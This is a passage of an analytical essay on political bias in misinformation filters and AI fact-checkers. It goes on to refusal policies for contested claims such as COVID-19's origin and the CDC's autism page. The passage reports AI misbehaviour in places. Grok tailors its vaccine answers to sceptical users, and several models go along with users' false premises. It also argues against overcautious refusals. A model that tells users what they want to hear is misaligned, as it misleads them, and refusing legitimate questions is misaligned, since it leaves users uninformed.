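| | Side A (both cases) | Side B, if it posts more false claims | Side B, if the filter is harsher on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims posted | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| False claims flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| True claims flagged | 45 | 40 | 120 |
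| Total flagged | 125 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of true claims flagged | 5% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 20% | 60% |

An auditor would need error rates, not just totals, to distinguish the two cases. To measure them, the auditor would collect true claims from each side and calculate the percentage the filter wrongly flags. A gap as wide as 5% versus 13.3% would usually be detectable with fewer than 200 true claims per side.

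Reviewing only the flagged claims takes less work, but it can mislead. When side B posts more false claims and the filter treats both sides alike, 36% of the flags against A are wrong, compared with 20% of those against B. A reviewer comparing these figures would wrongly conclude that the filter is biased against A. The percentages differ because A posts fewer false claims, so mistakes make up a larger share of the flags against it.

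### Suspensions on Twitter

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

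The researchers then examined the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the Trump group also shared more links to untrustworthy sites when only Republicans did the rating, so left-leaning raters can't easily explain the difference.

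So a policy against low-quality news that took no account of politics would have hit Trump supporters harder. But the researchers say their analysis can't rule out bias in Twitter's actual policy. Twitter also suspended people for reasons other than the news they shared. In January 2021, for example, it removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The difference in link sharing therefore may not explain the whole difference in suspensions. The researchers found similar patterns of sharing in seven other datasets covering 16 countries, but the users they studied were unusually political, and the results may not hold for conservatives in general.

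### Who gets Community Notes

Ratings of whole websites are weak evidence about individual claims. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined individual posts using Community Notes on X. They collected 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mostly from the accounts the poster followed. Republicans wrote the posts that drew 60% of all proposed notes. They also wrote the posts that drew 70% of the notes that reached "helpful" status, 2.3 times the Democratic share.

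That figure combines two gaps of about the same size. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. Raters then approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats', so the approval rate was also about 1.5 times as high.

The first gap may partly reflect who writes notes. Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* objects that Democrats may flag their opponents more for political gamesmanship. But raters on the other side should mostly reject notes written for that reason, which would lower the approval rate for notes on Republicans' posts. That rate was higher than the rate for notes on Democrats' posts. The notes on Joe Biden's posts may be an example of partisan flagging, since contributors proposed 1,011 and 13 reached "helpful" status.

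Republicans may have lowered the approval rate for notes on Democrats' posts by proposing hopeless notes like these, but that wouldn't have reduced the number of approved notes. Democrats' posts received only 5,911 approved notes, compared with 13,658 on Republicans' posts.

The counts still need a baseline. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans, so Republicans didn't attract more notes just by posting more. But this comparison doesn't account for audience size, and a post with more readers gives contributors more chances to spot an error. If Republicans' posts had larger audiences in those years, they would have attracted more notes even with the same rate of error, and notes per million views would be a better measure.

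The size of the gap also depends on the method. It falls to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one way of inferring party. Republicans' share of the posts with approved notes ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health, so the gap varies by topic but doesn't disappear. Approval by both sides doesn't prove that a note is right, but it makes the gap much harder to attribute to the politics of professional fact-checkers.

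### What Grok and Perplexity flagged

AI checkers show the same pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent from February to September 2025 to Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI service with an account on X. The people asking Grok were more often Republicans and those asking Perplexity were more often Democrats, but both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, so its owner's politics are unlikely to explain the result.

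These figures are again totals, and they cover only posts that users chose to ask about. Both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about Republicans' posts. If users mostly ask about dubious-looking posts by Republicans but about a more ordinary mix of posts by Democrats, the share of posts rated inaccurate would differ between the parties even if they were equally accurate overall.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, at rates not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

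These agreement rates can't show whether a bot's mistakes favour a party. If a bot disagrees with the humans on 45 of 100 posts, it might be too harsh on Republicans or too lenient on Democrats every time, or its mistakes might favour both parties equally. To find out, the researchers would have to report, for each party, how often the bot rejected posts that the humans accepted and how often it accepted posts that they rejected.

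The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They are therefore not repeating a common set of verdicts, though they could still share a political lean. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that the checker was Grok, their reactions split by party.

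### Changing only the speaker

Researchers can test for one kind of bias without deciding what is true. They give the model the same claim twice and change only the person who posted it. The claim is equally true both times, so a consistent difference in the verdicts must come from who posted it.

AlDahoul and Zaki used this method and found that seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, didn't doubt posters with lower-status jobs more than others. They tested 800 claims that PolitiFact had rated and showed each invented poster with four different jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards the lower-status posters by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and no other model showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

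A result like this means little if the model ignores the profile. To check for this, the researchers gave some posters a record of two earlier posts rated false, and every model became more suspicious of the claim. But when the models had to answer with just "true" or "false", three of them hardly reacted even to that record, so their equal verdicts across jobs are weak evidence of fairness.

AlDahoul and Zaki varied the poster's party only in open models, not in the commercial test. They used 552 politically neutral claims and added "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to the poster's profile. Training after pretraining lowered the probability of truth that Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B gave the Republican's claims relative to the Democrat's, and had the opposite effect on OLMo 2 32B. For a claim that a model rates about equally likely to be true or false, the shifts are roughly 0.8, 2.6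 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. These effects are small and inconsistent, and the test left out political claims, where a party label might matter most.

Party labels had a much larger effect on a different task. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) asked four older GPT and Llama models whether 200 Austrian policy statements were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The models saw each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to those two parties, but the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right ones. Telling the models to ignore party didn't remove the effect.

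This isn't a test of truth, and a party's name is reasonable evidence of what a vague sentence means. "An objective immigration policy" probably means different things to the Greens and the Freedom Party. But a fact-checking filter has to interpret a claim before checking it, so it could treat the same words as a stronger claim when they come from one party.

Calibration training can reward political stereotypes, so a model may also fail a speaker-swap test because it has learned a real difference between the sides. Suppose 10% of side A's claims and 20% of side B's are false, and false claims are four times as likely as true ones to cite no source. A new claim that cites no source then has a 31% chance of being false if someone from side A posted it and a 50% chance if someone from side B did. A model that learned these numbers would doubt a true claim more if it came from side B, which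 is discrimination in procedure. A developer can remove most of this effect by hiding the poster's identity from the filter, but this makes the filter somewhat less accurate.

Speaker swaps can't detect a filter that treats one side's claims more harshly no matter who posts them, so researchers have to change other things. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues replaced words in German claims with softer or harsher politically loaded ones, keeping the facts the same, to see whether six models would change their verdicts. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test that switches the "high" and "low" trust labels on pieces of evidence but leaves the claim, the evidence and the named sources unchanged. In two published examples, a small model changed its verdict after the switch in all five training runs. If a developer's trust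 labels were unfair to one side's outlets, that unfairness would carry over into the verdicts of a model like this, and swapping the speaker's party would not reveal it.

### When models argue for each side

AI models may also make false claims at different rates when they write in support of different sides. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in conversations with voters. An AI model from Perplexity then searched the web and scored the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100.

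In the 2024 US election, AI-written messages supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than those supporting Kamala Harris. In Canada's 2025 election, GPT's arguments for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre scored about 3 points lower than its arguments for Mark Carney. In Poland, the gap between the right-wing Karol Nawrocki and the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski was about 6 points. Twelve other models also wrote less accurate opening messages for Trump than for Harris. But on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, the arguments for and against were about equally accurate.

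If today's models behave the same way, a filter that treated both sides alike would correct essays for right-leaning candidates more often. The cause of the gap is uncertain. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". The candidates must matter too, since the American gap was several times larger than the Canadian and Polish ones. The researchers' regression also implies that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth, mainly because the arguments for Trump became more accurate.

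Lin and colleagues provide limited evidence that the scoring was fair. They tested a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the chatbots, using 207 news articles that Allen and colleagues had given to professional fact-checkers. Its average correlation with each professional was 0.69, slightly above the 0.62 among the professionals, but this is only indirect evidence about the scorer. The researchers also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the scorer's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. The average participant leaned towards agreeing with every evaluation, though only mildly, with an average rating of 4.37 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. Participants also saw the scorer's reasoning before they answered, which may have swayed them.

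The published examples suggest that the scores measure more than falsehood. The scorer gave 25 out of 100 to a passage crediting Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial economic growth, partly because much of that growth continued a trend that began under Barack Obama. How much credit a president deserves for growth is disputed. The scorer rated a passage about Trump's promises to protect Social Security as accurate but gave it 75 because it left out his earlier ambiguity. It also gave low scores to some praise of Harris, including a 0 for a passage it rated subjective and biased. So part of the 22.5-point gap may come from how the scorer treats opinion, omission and disputed causes. Researchers could estimate how much by splitting the messages into single claims and rescoring only those that are clearly checkable.

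### If the choice of claims and the labels share a bias

Sceptics can accept all these numbers and still object that the same kinds of people often choose which claims to examine and decide which ones are false. If both decisions favour the same political side, even the error rates will look fair.

Error rates reveal a filter's bias only if the auditor's truth labels don't share that bias. The filter that is harsher on side B wrongly flags 120 of B's 900 true claims. Suppose the auditor shares the filter's bias and mistakes 100 of B's true claims for false ones, including 80 that the filter flagged. By the auditor's count, B posted 200 false claims, and the filter caught 160 of them, or 80%. It wrongly flagged only 40 of the 800 claims the auditor counted as true, or 5%. A fair filter would produce the same figures for a side that makes more false claims.

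The sceptics' concern about the choice of claims has some support. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, counted PolitiFact's articles from January 2009 to January 2013 and found that it had checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republicans' statements and 56% of the Democrats' half true or worse.

The two economists argue that a checker who only wanted to catch falsehoods would not produce this pattern. In their model, such a checker concentrates on whichever politician is more likely to be lying, and that politician becomes more careful in response, until statements from both sides are equally likely to be false. An impartial checker should therefore find the same share of falsehoods on each side, even if one side has fewer facts to work with.

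In the model, two kinds of bias could produce PolitiFact's numbers. The checker might want to expose Republicans and vindicate Democrats. More surprisingly, it might slightly prefer catching Democrats' false statements. Democrats would then become more careful and get a lower share of false ratings.

The model's conclusion depends on politicians becoming more careful until the difference disappears, and on the checker caring only about catching falsehoods. PolitiFact says it tries to check all sides. A checker with that aim wouldn't keep shifting its attention to whoever lies more, so it could find unequal shares of falsehoods without favouring anyone.

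PolitiFact also says that it checks the party in power more often. The conservative columnist Graham (2025) quotes this remark in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, but disputes that PolitiFact's choices are non-partisan. A focus on the party in power could help explain PolitiFact's 1,124 checks of Trump. It doesn't explain why PolitiFact checked nearly twice as many Republican statements as Democratic ones from 2009 to 2013, when a Democrat was president, though the crowded Republican primary of 2011 and 2012 may account for some of those checks.

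Later data are more favorable to PolitiFact. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* examined how often it checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Prominence predicted who got checked and party did not, and 20% of the members received 90% of the checks. But the analysis doesn't cover which statements PolitiFact picked, and a checker could check both parties equally often while choosing one's careless remarks and the other's careful ones.

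Panels with members from both parties address the objection about labels better than the objection about selection. Community Notes contributors still choose which posts to write about, and X users choose what to ask Grok. To address both objections, researchers would need to sample claims at random from all posts before anyone had flagged them, giving more weight to widely read posts. Checkers from both parties would then label every sampled claim without seeing who had made it, and the researchers would publish each group's labels separately. The sample should include some claims that a recount or an official record later settles, so that researchers can catch mistakes both groups share.

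Finally, the researchers would run the filter on the same claims and report, for each side, the share of false claims it caught and the share of true claims it wrongly flagged. The filter might wrongly flag a larger share of one side's true claims under both groups' labels, and also on the claims settled by official records. If so, a difference in how often the two sides make false claims could not explain the gap. Reliably detecting a gap between wrongful flagging rates of 5% and 7% would take about 2,200 true claims from each side. Claims are easy to find, since X users sent Grok and Perplexity about 7,000 fact-checking requests a day in 2025. The main expense would be having people from both parties research thousands of them.

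## Refusing misinformation when the accepted answer may change

Even a careful audit can only compare a filter's decisions with what people know at the time. If the accepted answer later changes, a filter that looked accurate will turn out to have rejected true claims. The risk is greatest when a model refuses to discuss a claim as misinformation, because users then see neither the argument for it nor the evidence against it. Training a model to refuse is also more open to the charge of viewpoint discrimination than other kinds of training.

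### What developers forbid and what models do

Developers' published rules now mostly restrict deception rather than particular claims. Google's policy, for instance, depends on whether the user means to deceive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT declined to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT could decline without deciding whether any criticism of the prime minister was true.

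A rule against deception doesn't require labeling claims as true or false. Under such a rule, a model would refuse to write 100 fake testimonials from parents, whether the testimonials blamed vaccines for autism or praised vaccines.

A secret list of forbidden health claims would be harder to reconcile with developers' promises. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Model Spec that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour.

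When a user asks about a false claim, a model can refuse, correct the claim or present a debate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, compares two answers to a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. Neither is a refusal. The first mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated", which the paper classes as flattery because it goes along with the user's mistake. The better answer says that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was fraudulent, then offers to explain the evidence.

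Some models refuse reliably when users ask for propaganda. In 2025, researchers gave six chatbots 90 prompts asking for health disinformation, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. Some prompts asked directly, and others asked the chatbot to play a character or write fiction. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every time, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini often did not. None of the six topics involved exaggerating the safety of an officially recommended treatment, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT and Claude would resist such requests as consistently.

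Chatbots have had more trouble with ordinary health questions, and a model that refuses to write propaganda can still give a parent a poor answer. In a February 2025 test, five chatbots each answered ten questions on vaccines and ten on each of four other topics prone to misinformation (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). Developers have since replaced those models.

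### The origin of COVID-19

The history of Facebook's explicit list of forbidden claims during the pandemic shows what can go wrong. In March 2020, the company left theories about the origin of the virus to fact-checkers instead of removing them, because they "don't directly result in physical harm", according to Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020).

On 8 February 2021, the Facebook executive Rosen updated the post *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) to announce that the company would now remove claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines cause autism. Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, and it warned that it could remove pages and groups that repeatedly shared the listed claims. Rosen did not explain why Facebook would now remove the theory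 that COVID-19 was man-made, which it had previously considered harmless enough to leave up.

Facebook lifted the ban on the man-made claim 107 days later, on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* reported that President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies the same day to redouble their efforts to find the virus's origin.

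Little new evidence about the virus had appeared in those 107 days. The list changed mainly because respected people had started to treat the question as open. In March, a joint team of WHO and Chinese researchers called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the WHO said the question needed more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable.

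Facebook's list mentioned only a man-made virus, but AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described it as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had emerged from a laboratory. A virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made, for example if a researcher catches a virus collected from bats. A model trained to refuse the man-made claim could easily confuse the two claims in the same way and refuse both, because people usually discuss them together and in similar words.

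Official assessments have moved since then, and they still conflict.

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | WHO and Chinese researchers | A laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely" |
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the rest were undecided |
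| June 2023 | US intelligence agencies | The Energy Department had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory incident, and the CIA was undecided |
| January 2025 | CIA | A laboratory origin was more likely, with low confidence |
| April 2025 | White House | A new web page presented a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group | The available evidence favoured spread from animals, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the information it needed |

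That the virus leaked from a laboratory is therefore a contested empirical claim. The narrower claim that Facebook banned has less support, since almost all the US agencies had concluded by 2023 that the virus was not genetically engineered. A good answer would distinguish the two claims and report that most of the agencies had little confidence in their assessments. A model that relied on one official source would give a different answer depending on whether that source was the White House page or the WHO report.

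### Vaccines and autism

The autism claim on Facebook's list differs in that an official source changed its position while the evidence stayed the same. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had found no link between autism and either vaccines or their ingredients. On 19 November, as The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* describes, the CDC revised the page to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim.

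Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. KFF Health News reported that the CDC's group on developmental disabilities had no say in it. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without consulting the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*).

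Scientists objected at once. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reported that the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, none of which supported a link between vaccines and autism. Medical and patient groups called the idea "outdated, disproven" in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). Several doctors told CIDRAP News, in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, that the agency could no longer be trusted.

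The CDC's argument differs by vaccine. On the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, it acknowledges that major reviews found no association with autism and rated the strength of that evidence as high, but it objects that the studies were observational, meaning researchers compared existing groups of children instead of assigning vaccines at random. On other infant vaccines, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link to autism.

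The point about other vaccines is partly fair. Researchers have studied MMR far more than some of the others, so a model's answer would be an overstatement if it described the evidence as equally strong for each vaccine. But "studies have not ruled out the possibility" is true whether a claim has a 0.1% or a 40% chance of being right. No study can reduce a probability to zero, so by this standard almost no statement that something is harmless would count as evidence-based.

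The CDC's evidence for a link is weak. It notes that autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines have both risen since the 1980s, but so have many other things. It also discusses a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. The study found no increased risk of developmental disorders overall, but the CDC picks out a result from the supplementary material that showed a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born from 2007 to 2018. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some such results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "statistically significant" result is 64%.

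An automated filter that checked claims against sentences on this page could reach either verdict, because the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now followed by an asterisk, still appears just above text that calls the statement unfounded. The page's wording also depended partly on a political negotiation. In April 2026, the CDC explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. By September, the CDC had replaced that footnote with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, links the July revision to the chair's decision to support the nominee for CDC director.

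The government went further in August 2026, when President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. But *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that more than a year of research under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information.

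If a parent asks what the CDC recommends or believes, a model should answer accurately. If the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should explain that research has found no link, that the CDC changed its position in 2025, and that no new study prompted the change.

### What chatbots answer

Most leading models seem to follow the research on vaccine safety. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six of them with users who described themselves as anything from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting, and with users who stated no view. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). When users stated no view, the GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma models scored between 9.62 and 10. Claude scored 8.44 with those users but at least 9.87 with everyone who stated a view, including sceptics.

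Grok was the exception, scoring 6.98 when users gave no view, 5.21 with strongly sceptical users and 3.71 with moderately sceptical ones. An honest model gives everyone the same estimate, so this is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy, unless Grok's underlying estimate changed with each user. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, but a small judging error would not explain a drop of several points.

Users can also ask a model whether its sources deserve trust. In an exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, Grok cited CDC data on the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based vaccine preservative. When the user asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok answered that the agency had a strong record but had lost some people's trust through inconsistent messages during the pandemic. That is a reasonable general answer, but an agency can be right about side effects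 and wrong about autism, so a model has to judge each claim on its own evidence.

The audit's method would not work for the origin of COVID-19, because no position on that question deserves a 10. A researcher could instead check whether the model gives the same probabilities and describes the same official assessments to users who believe in a laboratory leak and users who believe in a natural origin. The researcher could also check whether the model confuses the claim that the virus leaked with the claim that it was engineered.

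### A list compared with graded confidence

Suppose scientists start with a 5% probability that a virus escaped from a laboratory. They then make three independent discoveries, each 2.33 times as likely if the virus escaped as if it didn't. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 2.33, so the probability rises to 11%, then 22%, then 40%. The table compares a calibrated model with a model that refuses to discuss any claim less than 25% likely.

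| Discoveries | Probability of an escape | Calibrated model | Model with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | "Very unlikely" | Refuses |
| One | 11% | "Unlikely, but there is some evidence for it" | Refuses |
| Two | 22% | "Possible, but a natural origin is over three times as likely" | Refuses |
| Three | 40% | "Uncertain, with a natural origin somewhat more likely" | Suddenly discusses it |

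Someone using the model that has a list learns nothing from the first two discoveries. After the third, the ban disappears, and the user may conclude that the developer had been hiding the truth, even though a natural origin is still more likely.

Treating an unlikely claim as certainly false adds little error while its probability is low. Under the Brier score, stating 0% when the real probability is *p* adds *p*² to the expected loss. If the probability rises from 5% to 40%, the added loss rises 64-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.16. A developer who lists a claim as false has to keep checking it because the error grows much faster than the probability.

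A long list of banned claims can also include true ones, even when each entry looks safe to ban. If a developer bans 100 claims that each have a 5% chance of being true, about five are probably true. If each has a 0.1% chance, the list still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including at least one true claim.

One advantage of a published list is that outsiders can read it and dispute its entries, while a trained model's confidence is hard for anyone to inspect. Users will also find it harder to persuade a model with a list to change its answer, and Grok's answers to vaccine sceptics show why that matters. Graded confidence works only if the model's confidence depends on evidence rather than on the user's opinion.

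Graded confidence still allows firm answers. If a claim has a 0.1% chance of being true, the calibrated answer is a plain "no", followed by the reasons. Calling such a claim "still debated" would also be poorly calibrated, because it would overstate the chance that the claim is true.

### Questions with false premises

Correcting a claim is usually better than refusing to discuss it, but the model has to notice the claim first. Users often assume a falsehood without stating it. Someone who asks "Which vaccine ingredient causes autism?", for example, has assumed that vaccines cause autism.

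Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with German politics. They took 38 policy statements from an official voting guide that records whether each party agrees with them. They asked questions that misstated a party's position, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency.

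GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 38.1% of its answers and accepted it in 41.4%. The rest were too vague to classify. Two smaller models did worse, with Llama rejecting 20.7% of the premises and Mistral 10.4%.

Ignorance explains only some of these failures. The researchers also asked the models directly about each position, six times in all. Even when GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts for only 53% of the questions. It also did better on direct questions when the right answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%), so it seems to have been biased toward agreeing with the user. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, but a developer who replaces refusals with corrections should test for this.

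Corrections can also be unequal. GPT-4o tended to reject false premises about the far-right AfD more often than those about other parties, even when it did poorly on direct questions about the AfD's position. Where it did well on direct questions, the left-wing Die Linke was a close second. Lachenmaier and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may have been copying the human habit of challenging controversial subjects, rather than opposing the right. Either way, users' questions about some parties get more scrutiny than their questions about others.

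### When a refusal can be principled

The case for refusing is strongest when someone could get hurt before a correction has time to work. Facebook removed posts claiming that drinking bleach cures the virus. If a user asks a chatbot how much bleach to drink, it should refuse to give a dose and say that bleach is poisonous. Few people would object, whatever their politics.

A rough calculation shows how harm and evidence combine. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Let *d* be the extra harm that a refusal prevents, compared with a correction, if the claim is false, and let *s* be the harm of withholding the claim if it is true. Refusing is better only if

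(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *s*.

When both harms are positive, this means that *p* must be below *d*/(*d* + *s*). For the bleach request, even if the two harms were equally large, the threshold would be 50%, and the chance that bleach is a cure is far below that.

For the origin of COVID-19, refusing prevents almost no more harm than correcting, while hiding a true answer could make the next pandemic harder to prevent. If *s* is 20 times *d*, the threshold is just under 5%, so the model should discuss the claim even if it is only 5% likely. For a parent's question about autism, *d* may even be negative, because a parent who gets no answer may turn to an anti-vaccine site. Refusing would then be worse than correcting even if the claim were certainly false.

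If a user instead asks for a leaflet telling other parents that vaccines cause autism, the model can add a correction, but the user can delete it before printing. Refusing may therefore prevent harm that a correction can't. The model could still offer to explain the CDC's argument and what researchers say about it.

People with different politics will disagree about the size of these harms, so a developer can't defend a refusal with the calculation alone. A refusal rule is easier to defend as principled if it meets four conditions:

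- The harm is serious, and a correction would come too late or never reach the people at risk.
- The evidence against the claim is strong and doesn't depend on a single official body.
- The developer applies the rule to equally false and harmful claims from every side.
- The developer publishes the rule, accepts challenges to it and reviews it when evidence changes.

The table applies them to the bleach request, the man-made claim when Facebook banned it and the autism leaflet.

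| Condition | Dose of bleach | "COVID-19 is man-made" | Autism leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Met | Not met, by Facebook's own reasoning in 2020 | Partly met, because the harm is real but slower |
| Evidence | Met | Not met, because the WHO team had not yet reported | Met for MMR, while direct evidence on some other vaccines is thinner |
| Equal application | Met if the model refuses doses of any poison as a cure | Unclear | Met only if the model also refuses leaflets that hide known side effects |
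| Route to revision | Easy to meet | Partly met | Depends on the developer |

Facebook's February 2021 examples of banned vaccine claims all made vaccines look worse than they are. None exaggerated their benefits or denied that they have side effects. Facebook might have had good reasons, since false claims against vaccines may have been more common or more dangerous. But to show that it had applied the rule equally, it would have had to publish how it chose the examples.

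Facebook had a way to revise its rules, but it was slow. By July 2022, its parent company Meta had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content and had begun to question whether it still needed such strict rules (Fortune, 2022). Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, for advice, and in 2023 the board told Meta to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims it was removing. This advice came two years late for posts that Facebook had taken down in early 2021.

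AI developers need a faster process, because removing a learned refusal usually means retraining the model, and they can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could give each entry a review date and specify in advance the kind of evidence that would justify removing it. For the autism leaflet, two large, independent studies that find a link might be enough, but a reworded government web page wouldn't be.

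## When the law may restrict falsehood without choosing a viewpoint

Facebook could ban a claim and lift the ban 107 days later because it is a private company. An American government that punished people for making the claims on Facebook's list would probably have lost in court. The Supreme Court lets governments punish some false statements, but usually only when the statement causes harm and the speaker is at fault. Even then, a government may not punish only one side's falsehoods.

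### A lie about a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal, with up to a year in prison for lying about the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act violated the First Amendment, though the six justices in the majority disagreed about why.

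Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices. The government had argued that false statements have no value in themselves, so the Constitution protects them only when punishing them would scare people out of saying true things. Kennedy replied that the earlier cases it quoted all involved some further harm, such as a damaged reputation or a fraud. The Supreme Court had never considered a law that targeted "falsity and nothing more". If Congress could make this lie a crime, he saw nothing to stop it from punishing lies on a list of other subjects, and he compared the result to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

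Kennedy therefore applied a very demanding test, under which the government must show that a restriction is actually necessary. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public respect medals less, and it could not show that other people's replies would fail to correct the lie. People had mocked Alvarez online, newspapers had exposed him, and a fellow board member had called on him to resign.

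Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, used a milder test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits. He thought lies about easily checked facts contribute little to public debate. But the Act applied everywhere, including at family dinners and in election campaigns, and prosecutors could use it selectively. They might charge a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero and ignore the same lie from someone with different politics. Breyer suggested a narrower law, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. Congress passed a narrower law in 2013. As Hudson explains in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, it covers only people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

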